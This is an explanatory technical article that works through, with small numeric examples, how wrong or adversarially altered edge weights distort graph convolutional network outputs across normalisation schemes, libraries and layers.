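# How corrupted edge weights distort graph convolution

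## What does a graph convolution do with an edge weight?

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network for graphs, which are sets of objects (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). It computes a description of each node by mixing the node's own data with its neighbours' data. In many graphs each edge also has a weight, a number that records how strong the connection is, such as how many messages two people exchanged or how closely two genes vary together. The network multiplies each neighbour's contribution by this weight, so a wrong weight changes the mixture even when all the edges are correct. Weights can be wrong because of ordinary errors, such as a faulty sensor or a log that counts some messages twice, but researchers have also built attacks that corrupt them deliberately.

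Kipf and Welling proposed the standard form of the network in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016). A graph of four nodes is enough to show how an edge weight enters the network's arithmetic.

### A network of messages

Ana and Ben work in a company's engineering department, Carla and Dev in sales. Last month Ana exchanged 15 messages with Ben and 9 with Carla, Carla exchanged 15 with Dev, and no other pair wrote to each other. The four people are the nodes, the three pairs who wrote are the edges, and the message counts are the edge weights. The weighted adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per person, with 15 in the cell for Ana and Ben and 0 in the cell for Ana and Dev. Each count covers messages in both directions, so it appears twice in the matrix, once in each person's row. Kipf and Welling's layer requires this symmetry because they limit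 it to undirected graphs.

Nodes also have features, which are numbers that describe a node apart from its connections. The only feature here is the share of a person's messages that contain program code, which is 0.5 for Ana, 0.8 for Ben, 0.1 for Carla and 0.2 for Dev. The feature matrix X has one row per node and one column per feature.

Suppose the company's records give the departments of Ben and Dev, and an analyst wants to predict those of Ana and Carla. Predicting the classes of some nodes from the known classes of others is called node classification. Ana's feature doesn't help, because 0.5 is exactly halfway between Ben's value and Dev's. But most of her messages went to or came from Ben, which suggests that she works in his department. This inference relies on homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to belong to the same class. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across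 Domains* (Bahi, 2026) reports that a few known labels are very useful on a homophilous graph, but that the same approach works poorly where homophily fails. The message counts, used as edge weights, make Ben a stronger clue to Ana's department than Carla, whereas without them the two would count equally.

### The layer, step by step

One layer of the network computes

H′ = ReLU(S H Θ).

H holds the current representation of every node, one per row, and in the first layer it is X. S is the propagation matrix, which comes from the edge weights. Θ holds the model parameters, which training adjusts. H′ holds the new representations.

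The first step in constructing S is to give each node a self-loop, an edge to itself with weight 1. This turns A into A + I, where I is the identity matrix. Without the self-loop, Ana's new representation would contain Ben's and Carla's data but none of her own.

Next, we compute each node's weighted degree d, the sum of the weights on its edges, including its self-loop. Ana and Carla each have a weighted degree of 1 + 15 + 9 = 25, and Ben and Dev each have 1 + 15 = 16.

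The third step is normalisation, which keeps people who write a great deal from ending up with enormous values. The standard GCN divides each weight by the square root of the product of the weighted degrees at the two ends of the edge:

sᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / √(dᵢ dⱼ).

For Ana and Ben this gives 15 / √(25 × 16) = 0.75. For Ana and Carla it gives 9 / 25 = 0.36, and for Ana's self-loop 1 / 25 = 0.04. These three coefficients are the non-zero entries in Ana's row of S.

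The aggregation step multiplies S by the features. Ana's aggregated value is 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.656. The layer then multiplies this value by the parameters Θ, which are the same for every node. If Θ were 2 and −1, Ana would have 1.312 and −0.656. The last step, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves her with 1.312 and 0.

Kipf and Welling use two such layers in their main experiments, with a softmax function in place of the final ReLU to turn the outputs into class probabilities. They adjust the parameters by gradient descent until the predictions fit the nodes whose classes are known. They compute the propagation matrix once, before training, and use it unchanged in both layers. All edges share the same parameters. If the log held 150 messages between Ana and Ben when the true count was 15, training could adapt Θ to the distorted data as a whole, but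 there would be no separate parameter to correct that edge's weight.

Aggregation accounts for much of the network's accuracy. On Cora, a graph of scientific papers and the citations between them, Kipf and Welling measured 81.5% accuracy with aggregation and 55.1% for a network that multiplied the features by parameters alone, without S. On Pubmed, another citation graph, the gap was smaller, 79.0% against 71.4%.

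### Row and symmetric normalisation

The division by √(dᵢ dⱼ) is called symmetric normalisation. A simpler alternative, row normalisation, divides each weight by the weighted degree of the receiving node only:

sᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / dᵢ.

If D is the diagonal matrix of weighted degrees, the row-normalised propagation matrix is D⁻¹(A + I), and the symmetric one is D^(−1/2)(A + I)D^(−1/2). The two give different results for Ana:

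| Contribution to Ana | Feature | Edge weight | Row coefficient | Symmetric coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (self-loop) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Carla | 0.1 | 9 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Sum of coefficients | | | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Aggregated value | | | 0.536 | 0.656 |

Row coefficients always add up to 1, so aggregation is a weighted average, and as long as no weight is negative the result lies between the smallest and largest input values. Symmetric coefficients can add up to more or less than 1, as Ana's do at 1.15 and Ben's at 0.81 (0.0625 for himself and 0.75 for Ana). They also depend on the sender's weighted degree. Ben's is lower than Ana's, so he counts for more in her symmetric sum than in her average. If Ben started writing to Dev as well, his symmetric coefficient in Ana's row would fall, even though Ana's own edges had not changed. Under row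 normalisation it would stay at 0.60.

The standard GCN uses symmetric normalisation, but the hand calculations in the following sections use row normalisation because an average is easier to follow. Leskovec (2023) makes the same simplification in his Stanford course on machine learning with graphs. He presents the layer as a sum divided by the node's degree and remarks that the original paper normalises slightly differently.

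The symmetric form comes from signal processing. Kipf and Welling started from filters defined on the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that compares each node with its neighbours. Computing those eigenvectors takes a lot of computation on a large graph, so they approximated the filter by a polynomial and kept only the terms up to first order. With a single parameter, this leaves the operator I + D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2), where D does not yet include self-loops. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, and applying it in many layers can make values explode or vanish. They fixed this by adding the self-loops before normalising, which gives the matrix S above. On Cora, the change raised accuracy from 79.2% to 81.5%.

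The self-loop keeps its weight of 1 whatever the unit of the other weights, so a node's share of its own average depends on that unit. With monthly message counts, Ana's own feature makes up only 4% of her average. If the company had recorded the average number of messages per week, a quarter of the monthly figures, her two edges would weigh 3.75 and 2.25, her weighted degree would be 7, and her own share would rise to about 14%, even though her behaviour would be the same. Kipf and Welling list the equal treatment of self-loops and other edges among the limiting assumptions of their model, and suggest multiplying the self-loop by a factor λ that could be learned in training. The assumption is fairly mild on a graph with weights of 1, but with large counts it nearly removes the node's own feature from its representation.

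Software libraries differ in how they normalise edge weights. The documentation page *torch_geometric.nn.conv.GCNConv* gives the formula used here for the GCN layer in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used programming library, with weighted degrees, symmetric normalisation, and a weight of 1 for every edge if the user supplies none. By default, the standard graph convolution in another library, DGL, multiplies each contribution by the edge weight but divides by the number of neighbours. According to its documentation, this is not equivalent to the weighted GCN of the original paper. With self-loops, Ana has three neighbours and Ben has two, so Ben's coefficient in Ana's row becomes 15 / √6, or about 6.1, and her aggregated value is about 5.4, compared with 0.656 under the standard formula. The weight enters only the numerator in this version, so a larger denominator does not offset an inflated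 weight. To get the published formula, DGL users can apply a separate normalising step that divides by weighted degrees. In its symmetric setting, that step stops with an error if any weight is zero or negative.

### Graphs with and without real weights

Kipf and Welling wrote their layer for an adjacency matrix that may be "binary or weighted", but they tested it only on binary ones. Cora has 2,708 papers in seven classes, with 1,433 word-occurrence features per paper and 5,429 citation links. In Cora and two other citation graphs, Citeseer and Pubmed, they gave each link a weight of 1 and each missing link a weight of 0. For NELL, a graph built from a database of facts, they entered a 1 wherever one or more edges joined two nodes, which discarded any information in the number of edges. Later work on the citation benchmarks has mostly used binary weights too. The accuracies quoted above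 therefore measure what the edges contribute, but not what graded weights would add.

Graphs from other fields carry real weights. In a traffic network, the nodes are often road sensors, and the weight falls as the distance between two sensors grows. Communication networks use counts of calls or messages as weights, and in biology a weight may be the correlation between the activity of two genes. The DGL user guide page *5.5 Use of Edge Weights* gives connection strengths and confidence scores as typical examples.

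This difference limits what we can learn from the benchmarks about corrupted weights. On Cora every legitimate weight is 1, so a weight of 1.7 is plainly an error, and a program could find it by looking for any value other than 0 or 1. But in the message network, a count of 19 between Ana and Ben is as plausible as a count of 15, and someone would have to check the messages to find out which is right.

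### The vocabulary of attacks

Much of what researchers know about damaged graphs comes from studying deliberate attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, defines the usual terms. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the graph on which a trained model makes predictions, and the model's parameters don't change. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph before training, so the model learns its parameters from the altered data. Carla's padding of the message log would be an evasion attack if she did it after the analyst had trained the classifier, and a poisoning attack if she did it before.

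Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the parameters, training data and labels, and can calculate how much each possible change would affect the prediction. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the training labels, but can see the graph and features and query the model for its outputs. Jin and colleagues place grey-box attacks in between, where the attacker might know the training labels but not the parameters, and would train a substitute model to plan the attack.

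The budget limits how much an attacker may change. Jin and colleagues give a typical version, which counts the entries of the adjacency and feature matrices that differ from the original and keeps the total below a fixed number. This measure is reasonable for a matrix of zeros and ones, since every changed entry changes by the same amount. It works poorly for message counts, because raising 15 to 16 uses as much of the budget as raising 15 to 15,000. A budget for weights also has to measure the size of the changes, for instance by adding up their absolute values.

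Jin and colleagues define the adjacency matrix as binary and sort the possible changes into altered features, added or deleted edges, and injected fake nodes, with no category for altered weights. An edge flip inserts a missing edge or deletes an existing one, while a weight perturbation changes the weights of existing edges without adding or removing any. Most published measurements concern edge flips, and we cannot assume they hold for weight perturbations.

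### Edge weights and model parameters

"Weight" can mean a number on an edge, but neural network researchers also commonly use it for a trained parameter. The notation varies between papers. Kipf and Welling write A for the adjacency matrix and W for the trained matrices, while *Label Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning via Graph Filtering* (2019) describes the same network with W for the adjacency matrix and Θ for the trained ones. DGL's graph convolution takes a "weight" input, which is a matrix of parameters, and a separate "edge_weight" input. In the sections that follow, "weight" always means a number on an edge, and "parameters" always means the trained matrices.

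The ambiguity is most misleading in the phrase "adversarial weight perturbation", which names a training method but sounds like an attack on edge weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Bojchevski and Huang, 2022) adapts the method to graphs from earlier work on images. At each training step, the method looks for a small change to the parameters, within a set limit, that raises the network's error as much as possible. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the error at that worse point. This is meant to find parameters around which the error stays low in every direction, because networks trained to such flat regions tend to do better on new data. The paper reports higher accuracy both on clean data and under attack. The adjacency matrix and the features stay fixed during the search, so the method never changes an edge weight.

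## What does one wrong weight do in a single layer?

Suppose a node i has the feature +1 and three neighbours: a and b, which also have +1, and c, which has −1. Positive features indicate one class and negative features the other, so i is in the same class as a and b. The three edges and i's self-loop each have weight 1, so i has a weighted degree of 4. With row normalisation, i's average is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, which has the correct sign.

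If someone enters the weight between i and c as 2 by mistake, the average falls to (1 + 1 + 1 − 2) / 5 = 0.2. With a weight of 3, it is exactly 0. With a weight of 4, it is −0.143, which puts i in the wrong class even though all the edges are in the right place and no feature has changed.

The results below are algebra on the layer defined above, except where a named paper reports a measurement.

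### The formula

Let d be i's weighted degree before the error and h its average. The weighted sum over i and its neighbours is then d × h. If the weight on the edge from a neighbour j rises by δ, the sum grows by δxⱼ, where xⱼ is j's feature, and the degree grows by δ. The new average is

h′ = (dh + δxⱼ) / (d + δ),

and subtracting h gives the change:

h′ − h = δ / (d + δ) × (xⱼ − h).

For c, an error of 1 gives 1/5 × (−1 − 0.5) = −0.3, which is the fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

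The factor (xⱼ − h) is the gap between the neighbour's feature and the current average. If the gap is zero, any positive weight gives the same average. If the neighbour's feature is on the helpful side of the average, a weight that is too high improves the result. For example, doubling a's weight instead of c's would raise i's average from 0.5 to 0.6. An inflated weight therefore does harm only when the neighbour moves the average in the wrong direction.

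The factor δ / (d + δ) is the fraction of the gap between the old average and xⱼ that the error closes. It is below 1 for any positive δ, so the average moves towards xⱼ without reaching it. The average moves half the distance when δ equals the old weighted degree d. Each added unit of error moves it less than the one before. Raising c's weight from 1 to 2 lowers i's average by 0.3, the next unit lowers it by 0.2, and the one after that by 0.143. At a weight of 100, i's average is −0.942, still above c's value of −1.

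We can also turn the formula round to find how large an error must be to push the average to a given cut-off t:

δ = d(h − t) / (t − xⱼ).

With t = 0 this gives 4 × 0.5 / 1 = 2, so c's weight must reach 3. If the cut-off doesn't lie between h and xⱼ, no increase in that weight can reach it.

This limit depends on the neighbour's feature staying fixed. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead considers an added neighbour whose feature goes to infinity, which makes the average go to infinity too. The paper therefore gives the weighted mean the lowest possible breakdown point (the fraction of bad inputs at which an estimate can become arbitrarily wrong).

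### When a high degree protects a node

The larger d is, the less an error of a given size matters. If a node has ten times as many connections in the same proportions, its self-loop and 29 neighbours have +1, and 10 neighbours have −1. Its average is again 0.5, but doubling the weight of one opposing neighbour lowers it only to 0.463. That weight would have to rise from 1 to 21 to bring the average to zero.

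This protection comes from having many edges, and a node can have a high weighted degree without them. Ana, from the message network, has a weighted degree of 25 but only two neighbours. Suppose the log counts every message between her and Carla twice, making the weight 18 instead of 9. This error of 9 moves Ana's average 9/34, or about 26%, of the way to Carla's feature. In the four-node example, doubling c's weight moves i's average only 20% of the way to c's feature, although i's weighted degree is much lower than Ana's.

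When an error multiplies a weight, its effect depends on the edge's share of the weighted degree. If an edge makes up a share p of the degree and its weight doubles, the average moves p / (1 + p) of the way to the neighbor's value. Carla's edge makes up 36% of Ana's degree, and c's makes up 25% of i's. The double counting lowers Ana's average from 0.536 to 0.421. If the analyst had put the cut-off between the departments at 0.5, this would move Ana from engineering to sales. Three extra messages would be enough to do so, since a weight of 12 gives 0.489.

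The gap can also outweigh the protection of a high degree. Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN on Cora and tried every possible single-edge change at each node. One change altered the predicted class of a node with a degree of 12, even though every node within two hops shared its class. They added and deleted edges rather than changing weights, so their experiment doesn't show how large a weight error such a node could withstand.

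### Amplification and dilution

The formula combines two effects, amplification and dilution. When c's weight doubles, amplification raises c's share of the average from 0.25 to 0.40. The shares must still add up to 1, so those of a, b and i's self-loop each fall from 0.25 to 0.20. This dilution affects neighbours whose weights are correct.

| Contribution to i's average | Before | After | Change |
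|---|---|---|---|
| c | −0.25 | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| a, b and the self-loop | 0.75 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 |

The two effects are equal here only because c's feature is as far below zero as the others are above it. If c's feature were 0, c would contribute nothing before or after the error, but doubling its weight would still reduce i's average from 0.75 to 0.60, entirely through dilution. A program that inspected only what c sends to i would miss this reduction.

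An error that enters after normalisation is not diluted. This could happen if a fault corrupted an entry of the stored propagation matrix. The other shares would then stay the same, but the error's effect could grow without limit. Adding 1 to c's raw weight lowers i's average by 0.3, whereas adding 1 to c's stored coefficient lowers the result by 1, and adding 100 lowers it by 100.

### From the average to the layer's output

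Real nodes have many features, and the formula applies to each of them. The whole vector of averages moves in a straight line towards the neighbour's feature vector. The layer then multiplies it by the parameters Θ, so the error before ReLU is

δ / (d + δ) × (xⱼ − h)Θ.

How much the error affects the classification depends on the parameters. If c differs from i's average only in features that have little importance under the parameters, the classification will barely change, however large the difference is.

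ReLU can hide an error or limit its effect. With Θ = 1, i's output falls from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0 as c's weight rises from 1 to 2 to 3, and it stays at 0 for larger weights. With Θ = −1, the output is 0 for all three weights and rises to 0.143 at a weight of 4. A layer usually has many outputs, though, and an error that leaves one of them at zero may change another.

The error also reaches c, because an undirected edge contributes to the averages at both ends. Node c's only edges are its self-loop and the edge to i, so its average is (−1 + 1) / 2 = 0 when the weight is correct and (−1 + 2) / 3 = 0.333 when the weight is 2. Under row normalisation, the averages at a and b stay the same because none of their own weights has changed.

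### Symmetric normalisation

Symmetric normalisation also depends on the sender's weighted degree. Nodes a, b and c each have a weighted degree of 2. Before the error, each has a coefficient of 1 / √(4 × 2) = 0.354 in i's sum and the self-loop has 1/4, which gives a total of 0.604.

Doubling c's weight raises i's degree to 5 and c's to 3. Amplification raises c's coefficient to 2 / √(5 × 3) = 0.516. Dilution multiplies the coefficients of a and b by √(4/5) = 0.894, reducing them to 0.316 each, and reduces the self-loop's coefficient to 0.20. The total falls by 0.288 to 0.316. Amplification accounts for 0.163 of the loss and dilution for 0.125.

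| Weight between i and c | i's average, row normalisation | i's sum, symmetric normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.604 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 0.000 | 0.132 |
| 4 | −0.143 | 0.001 |
| 10 | −0.538 | −0.367 |
| 100 | −0.942 | −0.831 |

The sum changes sign just above a weight of 4, compared with 3 under row normalisation. This small advantage is specific to this graph and partly reflects a higher starting value. The sender's degree can also change the relative size of the two effects. If c were a hub with a weighted degree of 100, its coefficient would rise only from 0.05 to 0.089, and about three quarters of the damage to i would come from dilution.

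Under symmetric normalisation, the error also reaches nodes that are not on the corrupted edge, even in a single layer. Node a's aggregated value falls from 0.854 to 0.816 because i's higher degree reduces i's coefficient in a's sum.

If an error inflates the weight w in both directions of an edge, the coefficient can't exceed w / (w + 1), because w counts toward both endpoints' degrees and each endpoint also has a self-loop. But graph libraries commonly store an undirected edge as two directed edges, each with its own weight, and an error might affect only one of them. In PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gcn_conv*, a node's weighted degree is by default the sum of the weights on its incoming edges. If the weight from c to i becomes 100 while the weight from i to c stays at 1, i's degree rises to 103 but c's remains 2. The coefficient is then 100 / √(103 × 2),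 or about 7, and i's sum is −6.8.

The formula in DGL's *EdgeWeightNorm* uses the sender's outgoing weights and the receiver's incoming weights. With the same error, c's degree would be 101 and the coefficient 0.98. The two libraries agree when the stored weights are symmetric, but when the weight is wrong in only one direction, the coefficient is bounded only in DGL's version. Checking whether the two stored weights of each edge match would reveal this kind of error.

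### Measurements of the effect of normalisation

Published experiments support the idea that dividing by the weighted degree reduces damage, although the clearest of them did not alter existing weights. In *PEANUT*, Kohli and Sikdar (2026) attacked trained networks by adding new nodes with weighted edges. The new nodes had features of zero, and there were 5% as many of them as original nodes. Kohli and Sikdar compared GraphSAGE, which averages over neighbours, with GIN, which adds the neighbours' features without dividing. They then swapped the two aggregation methods and repeated the attack.

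| Network and dataset | Accuracy lost with averaging (points) | Accuracy lost with plain sums (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, Cora | 3.09 | 49.26 |
| GIN, Cora | 4.70 | 51.74 |
| GraphSAGE, Pubmed | 0.79 | 44.94 |
| GIN, Pubmed | 11.28 | 40.04 |

When Kohli and Sikdar moved the aggregation method from one network to the other, the protection moved with it, which is good evidence that averaging was responsible. But the protection depended heavily on the features of the new nodes. When they gave those nodes uniformly random features, scaled to the average length of the real ones, GraphSAGE lost 54.52 points on Cora. Averaging limits how much of the gap an inflated weight can cross, but if the gap is large, a small part of it may be enough to change the prediction.

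Kohli and Sikdar also tested an attacker who can write directly to the normalised matrix, using a simplified GCN without ReLU between the layers. Adding two nodes to Cora through the raw adjacency matrix lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, while adding them through the normalised matrix lowered it by 59.20 points. These perturbations were large and deliberately chosen, so the figures can't be used to predict the effect of one faulty entry. They are consistent with the algebra, in which an error that enters after normalisation has no denominator to offset it.

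In *SEA*, Wang (2025) doubled the weights of a random 10% of Cora's edges from 1 to 2, the same change as in the four-node example. This served as a comparison for a targeted attack. Averaged over ten trials, the GCN's accuracy rose by 0.25 percentage points. Wang suggests that the random changes may have acted as regularisation, a mild disturbance that helps a network generalise. Another possible explanation follows from the formula. Most edges in Cora connect papers of the same class, so most of the inflated weights belonged to neighbours that were already moving the average towards the correct class.

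The same random changes lowered GraphSAGE's score by 0.23 points. Wang attributes this to its weighted averaging and argues that degree normalisation tends to dampen such noise in the GCN. The algebra gives little support for that contrast, since a weighted average also divides by the weighted degree. In the four-node example, the two methods lose almost the same amount, 0.300 and 0.288. The networks also differed in other ways, including the size of their hidden layers, and a gap of half a point is too small to be conclusive.

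### Scaling every weight

A wrong unit or a faulty conversion can multiply all the weights in a graph by the same number. If the self-loops are multiplied as well, the layer's output doesn't change, because the number cancels in both kinds of normalisation. But in practice the self-loops stay at 1, as they did with the weekly message counts.

Multiplying all of i's edge weights by k makes its average (1 + k) / (1 + 3k), which is 0.5 with the correct weights. The average falls to 0.429 if the weights double and to 0.355 if they are ten times too large. It rises to 0.846 if they are ten times too small. Because the result always lies between i's own feature, +1, and the plain average of its neighbours, 0.333, a scaling error can never make i's average negative. It could do so for a node whose neighbours mostly belong to the other class.

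A heavier self-loop reduces the effect of a single wrong weight, because it raises the degree. PyTorch Geometric has an option that sets the self-loop to 2. With it, i starts at 0.6, and doubling c's weight lowers i by 0.267 instead of 0.3. The option doesn't solve the scaling problem, because the self-loop is still fixed. Kipf and Welling's adjustable factor λ would solve it only if λ grew in proportion to the other weights.

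### Weights that are too low

The formula also works for a negative δ, as long as the degree stays positive. A weight that is too low moves the average away from the neighbour's feature, so the harm comes from losing a helpful neighbour. If a's weight falls from 1 to 0.5, i's average drops from 0.5 to 0.429. If it falls to 0, the average drops to 0.333. Node c's share of the average rises from 0.25 to 0.286 and then to 0.333, even though its own weight hasn't changed.

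Lowering a's weight by 1 does less damage here than raising c's by 1, because a is closer to the average than c is. If both were equally far from the average, lowering would do more damage. With a weighted degree of 4, a decrease of 1 moves the average by a third of its distance from the neighbour's feature, while an increase of 1 moves it by a fifth, because the decrease shrinks the denominator. But if weights can't be negative, a weight can only be lowered to zero, whereas it can be raised until the average nearly reaches the neighbour's feature. To bring i's average to zero by lowering weights, an attacker would have to remove the influence of both a and b.

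### Negative weights

The limits above assume that no weight is negative. Negative weights are valid in some graphs, such as a gene network whose weights are correlations, but in others they can only be errors. Either way, a negative weight reduces the weighted degree, which the layer divides by. The next table shows what happens to i under row normalisation when the weight of its helpful neighbour a becomes negative.

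| Weight between i and a | i's weighted degree | i's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.333 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −2 | 1 | −1 |
| −2.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| −2.9 | 0.1 | −19 |
| −3 | 0 | undefined |
| −3.1 | −0.1 | 21 |

Every feature in the graph is +1 or −1, yet the average can now be arbitrarily large in either direction. The coefficients still add up to 1, but they no longer all lie between 0 and 1. When a's weight is −2.9, the coefficients of b, c and the self-loop are 10 each and a's is −29. When the degree is near zero, a small further error also changes the average greatly. Moving the weight from −2.9 to −3.1 changes it from −19 to 21.

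Symmetric normalisation fails earlier, because a's degree reaches zero before i's does. At a weight of −0.9, a's degree is 0.1 and i's sum is −1.49. At −0.99, a's degree is 0.01 and i's sum is −6.49, while a's aggregated value rises to about 93. At −1 the formula divides by zero, and below −1 it requires the square root of a negative number.

PyTorch Geometric's code handles only a degree of exactly zero. It replaces the infinite factor with 0, which removes a from i's sum and sets a's own aggregated value to 0 without a warning. It doesn't check for negative degrees, so the square root produces "not a number", which spreads to every sum that includes the node. That failure is easy to notice. A weight of −0.99 is more dangerous because it produces a normal-looking number that is far too large. DGL's check for negative weights would catch the −0.99 weight under symmetric normalisation, but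 the documentation lists no such check for row normalisation.

Researchers working on signed graphs, in which negative edges represent relations such as distrust, have long known about the problem. The *Handbook of Network Analysis* (2014) points out that a node with equal numbers of positive and negative edges gets a degree of zero if we simply add up the weights. *Signed Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the normalised Laplacian, the matrix from which the GCN derives, is then not well defined. *SigMaNet* (2022) restricts the Laplacian to undirected graphs without negative weights. Adding self-loops only moves the point at which the degree becomes zero, as the example shows.

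The usual remedy is to sum the absolute values of the weights when computing the degree. *Spectral Theory of Unsigned and Signed Graphs. Applications to Graph Clustering* (2016), a survey, calls this simple and traces it to earlier work on signed graphs and surface reconstruction. *Nonlinear Laplacians Improve Signed-Directed Graph Learning* (2026) still follows the convention, counting both positive and negative edges towards a node's total degree.

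If i's degree is computed from absolute weights, a weight of −2.9 on a's edge gives a degree of 5.9 and an average of −0.322, instead of −19. No average can then exceed the largest feature in absolute value. A wrong sign still changes the average. If a's weight changes from 1 to −1, i's degree stays at 4 and its average falls from 0.5 to 0. The other coefficients don't change, so there is no dilution, and the entire change comes from the reversal of a's contribution.

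If negative weights have no meaning in a graph, the user can replace them with zero before normalising. Kohli and Sikdar expect defenders to do this, so they design their attack to keep as many weights positive as possible. In the example, replacing a's −2.9 with zero gives i an average of 0.333, so i keeps its correct class but loses a's contribution. In a graph where negative weights have meaning, the same step would delete information.

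## How far does the error travel through further layers?

Both layers of the standard GCN use the same propagation matrix, so a wrong edge weight introduces error twice. The first layer computes distorted averages, and the second combines them using the same wrong weight. As in the single-layer case, results without a named source follow algebraically from the layer's equation.

### Two layers with the same wrong weight

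Let E be the corrupted propagation matrix minus the correct one, so that the network multiplies by S + E instead of S. If we leave out ReLU and the parameters, two correct layers turn the features X into S²X, and two corrupted layers turn them into (S + E)²X. The difference is

(SE + ES + E²)X.

The matrix on the right acts first. In SE, the first layer makes an error and the second aggregates it correctly. In ES, the first layer is correct and the second applies the wrong weight to its outputs. E² is the error that the second layer makes on the first layer's error.

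In the four-node example, i has the neighbours a, b and c, and only c has the feature −1. With row normalisation and the correct weights, one layer gives 0.5 for i, 1 for a and b, and 0 for c. If the weight between i and c is 2 instead of 1, the first layer gives 0.2 for i and 0.333 for c, while a and b stay at 1. The second layer gives the following values.

| Node | Correct value | Change from SE | Change from ES | Change from E² | Corrupted value |
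|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0.625 | +0.008 | −0.125 | +0.065 | 0.573 |
| a and b | 0.750 | −0.150 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |
| c | 0.250 | +0.017 | +0.083 | −0.106 | 0.244 |

Nodes a and b change the most, although their own edges are all correct. Half of a's average comes from i, so a takes on half of i's first-layer error of −0.3. Node i falls by only 0.052, compared with 0.3 in the first layer, because the edge is undirected. The inflated weight pulls i towards c but also pulls c towards i, so by the second layer c is at 0.333 instead of 0. Since c is now closer to i, doubling c's weight does less harm.

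This recovery depends on c having no other neighbours. Suppose c also has many neighbours of its own class, which keep its average at almost exactly −1 whatever the weight of its edge to i. Then i's correct second-layer value is (0.5 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.375, and its corrupted value is (0.2 + 1 + 1 − 2) / 5 = 0.04. The error at i is now 0.335, slightly larger than in one layer, and a weight of about 2.16 would bring i to zero, compared with 3 in a single layer. This second case is probably more typical of homophilous graphs, where a neighbour from another class usually has neighbours of its own class.

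The first-layer outputs in the original example are all zero or positive, so a ReLU between the layers would change nothing. With c held at −1, the ReLU would replace c's output with 0, and i would fall from 0.625 to 0.44. A real network has many outputs per node, and some of them would still carry information about c's class.

The same thing happens in the message network. If the log counts Ana's messages with Carla twice, Ben's second-layer value falls from 0.535 to 0.427, even though the log records all of Ben's own messages correctly. Ana's value has 15/16 of the weight in Ben's average, so nearly all of the error in her value passes to his.

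### The reach of the error in hops

With row normalisation, a wrong weight on the edge between i and j affects only those two nodes in the first layer. Each later layer can carry the error one hop further, so after L layers it can reach nodes up to L − 1 hops from the nearer endpoint.

With symmetric normalisation, the error already reaches the neighbours of i and j in the first layer, so after L layers it can be L hops from i or j, one hop further than with row normalisation. In the standard two-layer GCN, one wrong weight can therefore alter predictions two hops away. For example, if node a had another neighbour besides i, two symmetric layers could change that neighbour's value, but two row-normalised layers could not.

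Within this reach, the size of the error depends on the coefficients along its path. If a had a weighted degree of 20 instead of 2, only a twentieth of i's error would reach it, and a's value would fall by 0.015 instead of 0.15. A wrong weight at a hub can affect hundreds of nodes in two layers, but the hub's own average changes little if its degree is high compared with the error in the weight.

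### Larger errors and more layers

A larger weight on c's edge always moves i further towards −1 in a single layer, but not in two. At a weight of 100, i's first-layer value is −0.942 and c's is 0.980, because the two nodes have almost swapped features. The second layer swaps them back, which leaves i at 0.962, higher than its correct value. A third layer swaps them again and leaves i at −0.886.

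Nodes a and b are not part of the exchange. At a weight of 100, a's value after two layers is 0.029, compared with 0.75 when the weight is correct. An analyst who checked only the two endpoints in a two-layer network would see that i has the right sign and could miss the error in neighboring nodes.

When the error is modest, adding layers spreads the damage more evenly. The next table shows the change at each node when c's weight is 2, for different numbers of row-normalised linear layers. The last column previews the worst-case bound derived below.

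| Layers | Change at i | Change at a and b | Change at c | Largest change the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.300 | 0 | +0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | −0.052 | −0.150 | −0.006 | 0.667 |
| 3 | −0.141 | −0.101 | +0.026 | 1.000 |
| 4 | −0.091 | −0.121 | −0.059 | 1.333 |
| Very many | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.100 | no limit |

The changes settle at −0.1 because repeated averaging on a connected graph gives every node the same value, the mean of all the features weighted by degree. That mean is 0.6 with the correct weights and 0.5 with the wrong one. If D is the sum of all weighted degrees and m is the correct mean, an error of δ on the edge between i and j moves the mean by

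2δ / (D + 2δ) × ((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2 − m).

In the example D is 10, so one wrong weight matters a good deal. In a graph where D is 10,000, the same error would move the common value by about 0.0001. Great depth therefore makes one wrong weight almost harmless in a large graph, but it also makes the network useless for classification because all nodes end up alike, an effect called oversmoothing. With the usual two or three layers, the error is still concentrated near the corrupted edge.

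### A worst-case bound

We can also limit the error in a network with ReLU and parameters. Let H be the correct output of one layer and Ĥ the corrupted output. Before parameters and ReLU, the next layer's error is

(S + E)Ĥ − SH = (S + E)(Ĥ − H) + EH.

The first term is the error from earlier layers, passed on by the corrupted matrix. The second is the error this layer would add even if its inputs were correct. *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks Sensitivity under Probabilistic Error Model* (Wang, Ollila and Vorobyov, 2022) uses the same split to follow the error from layer to layer.

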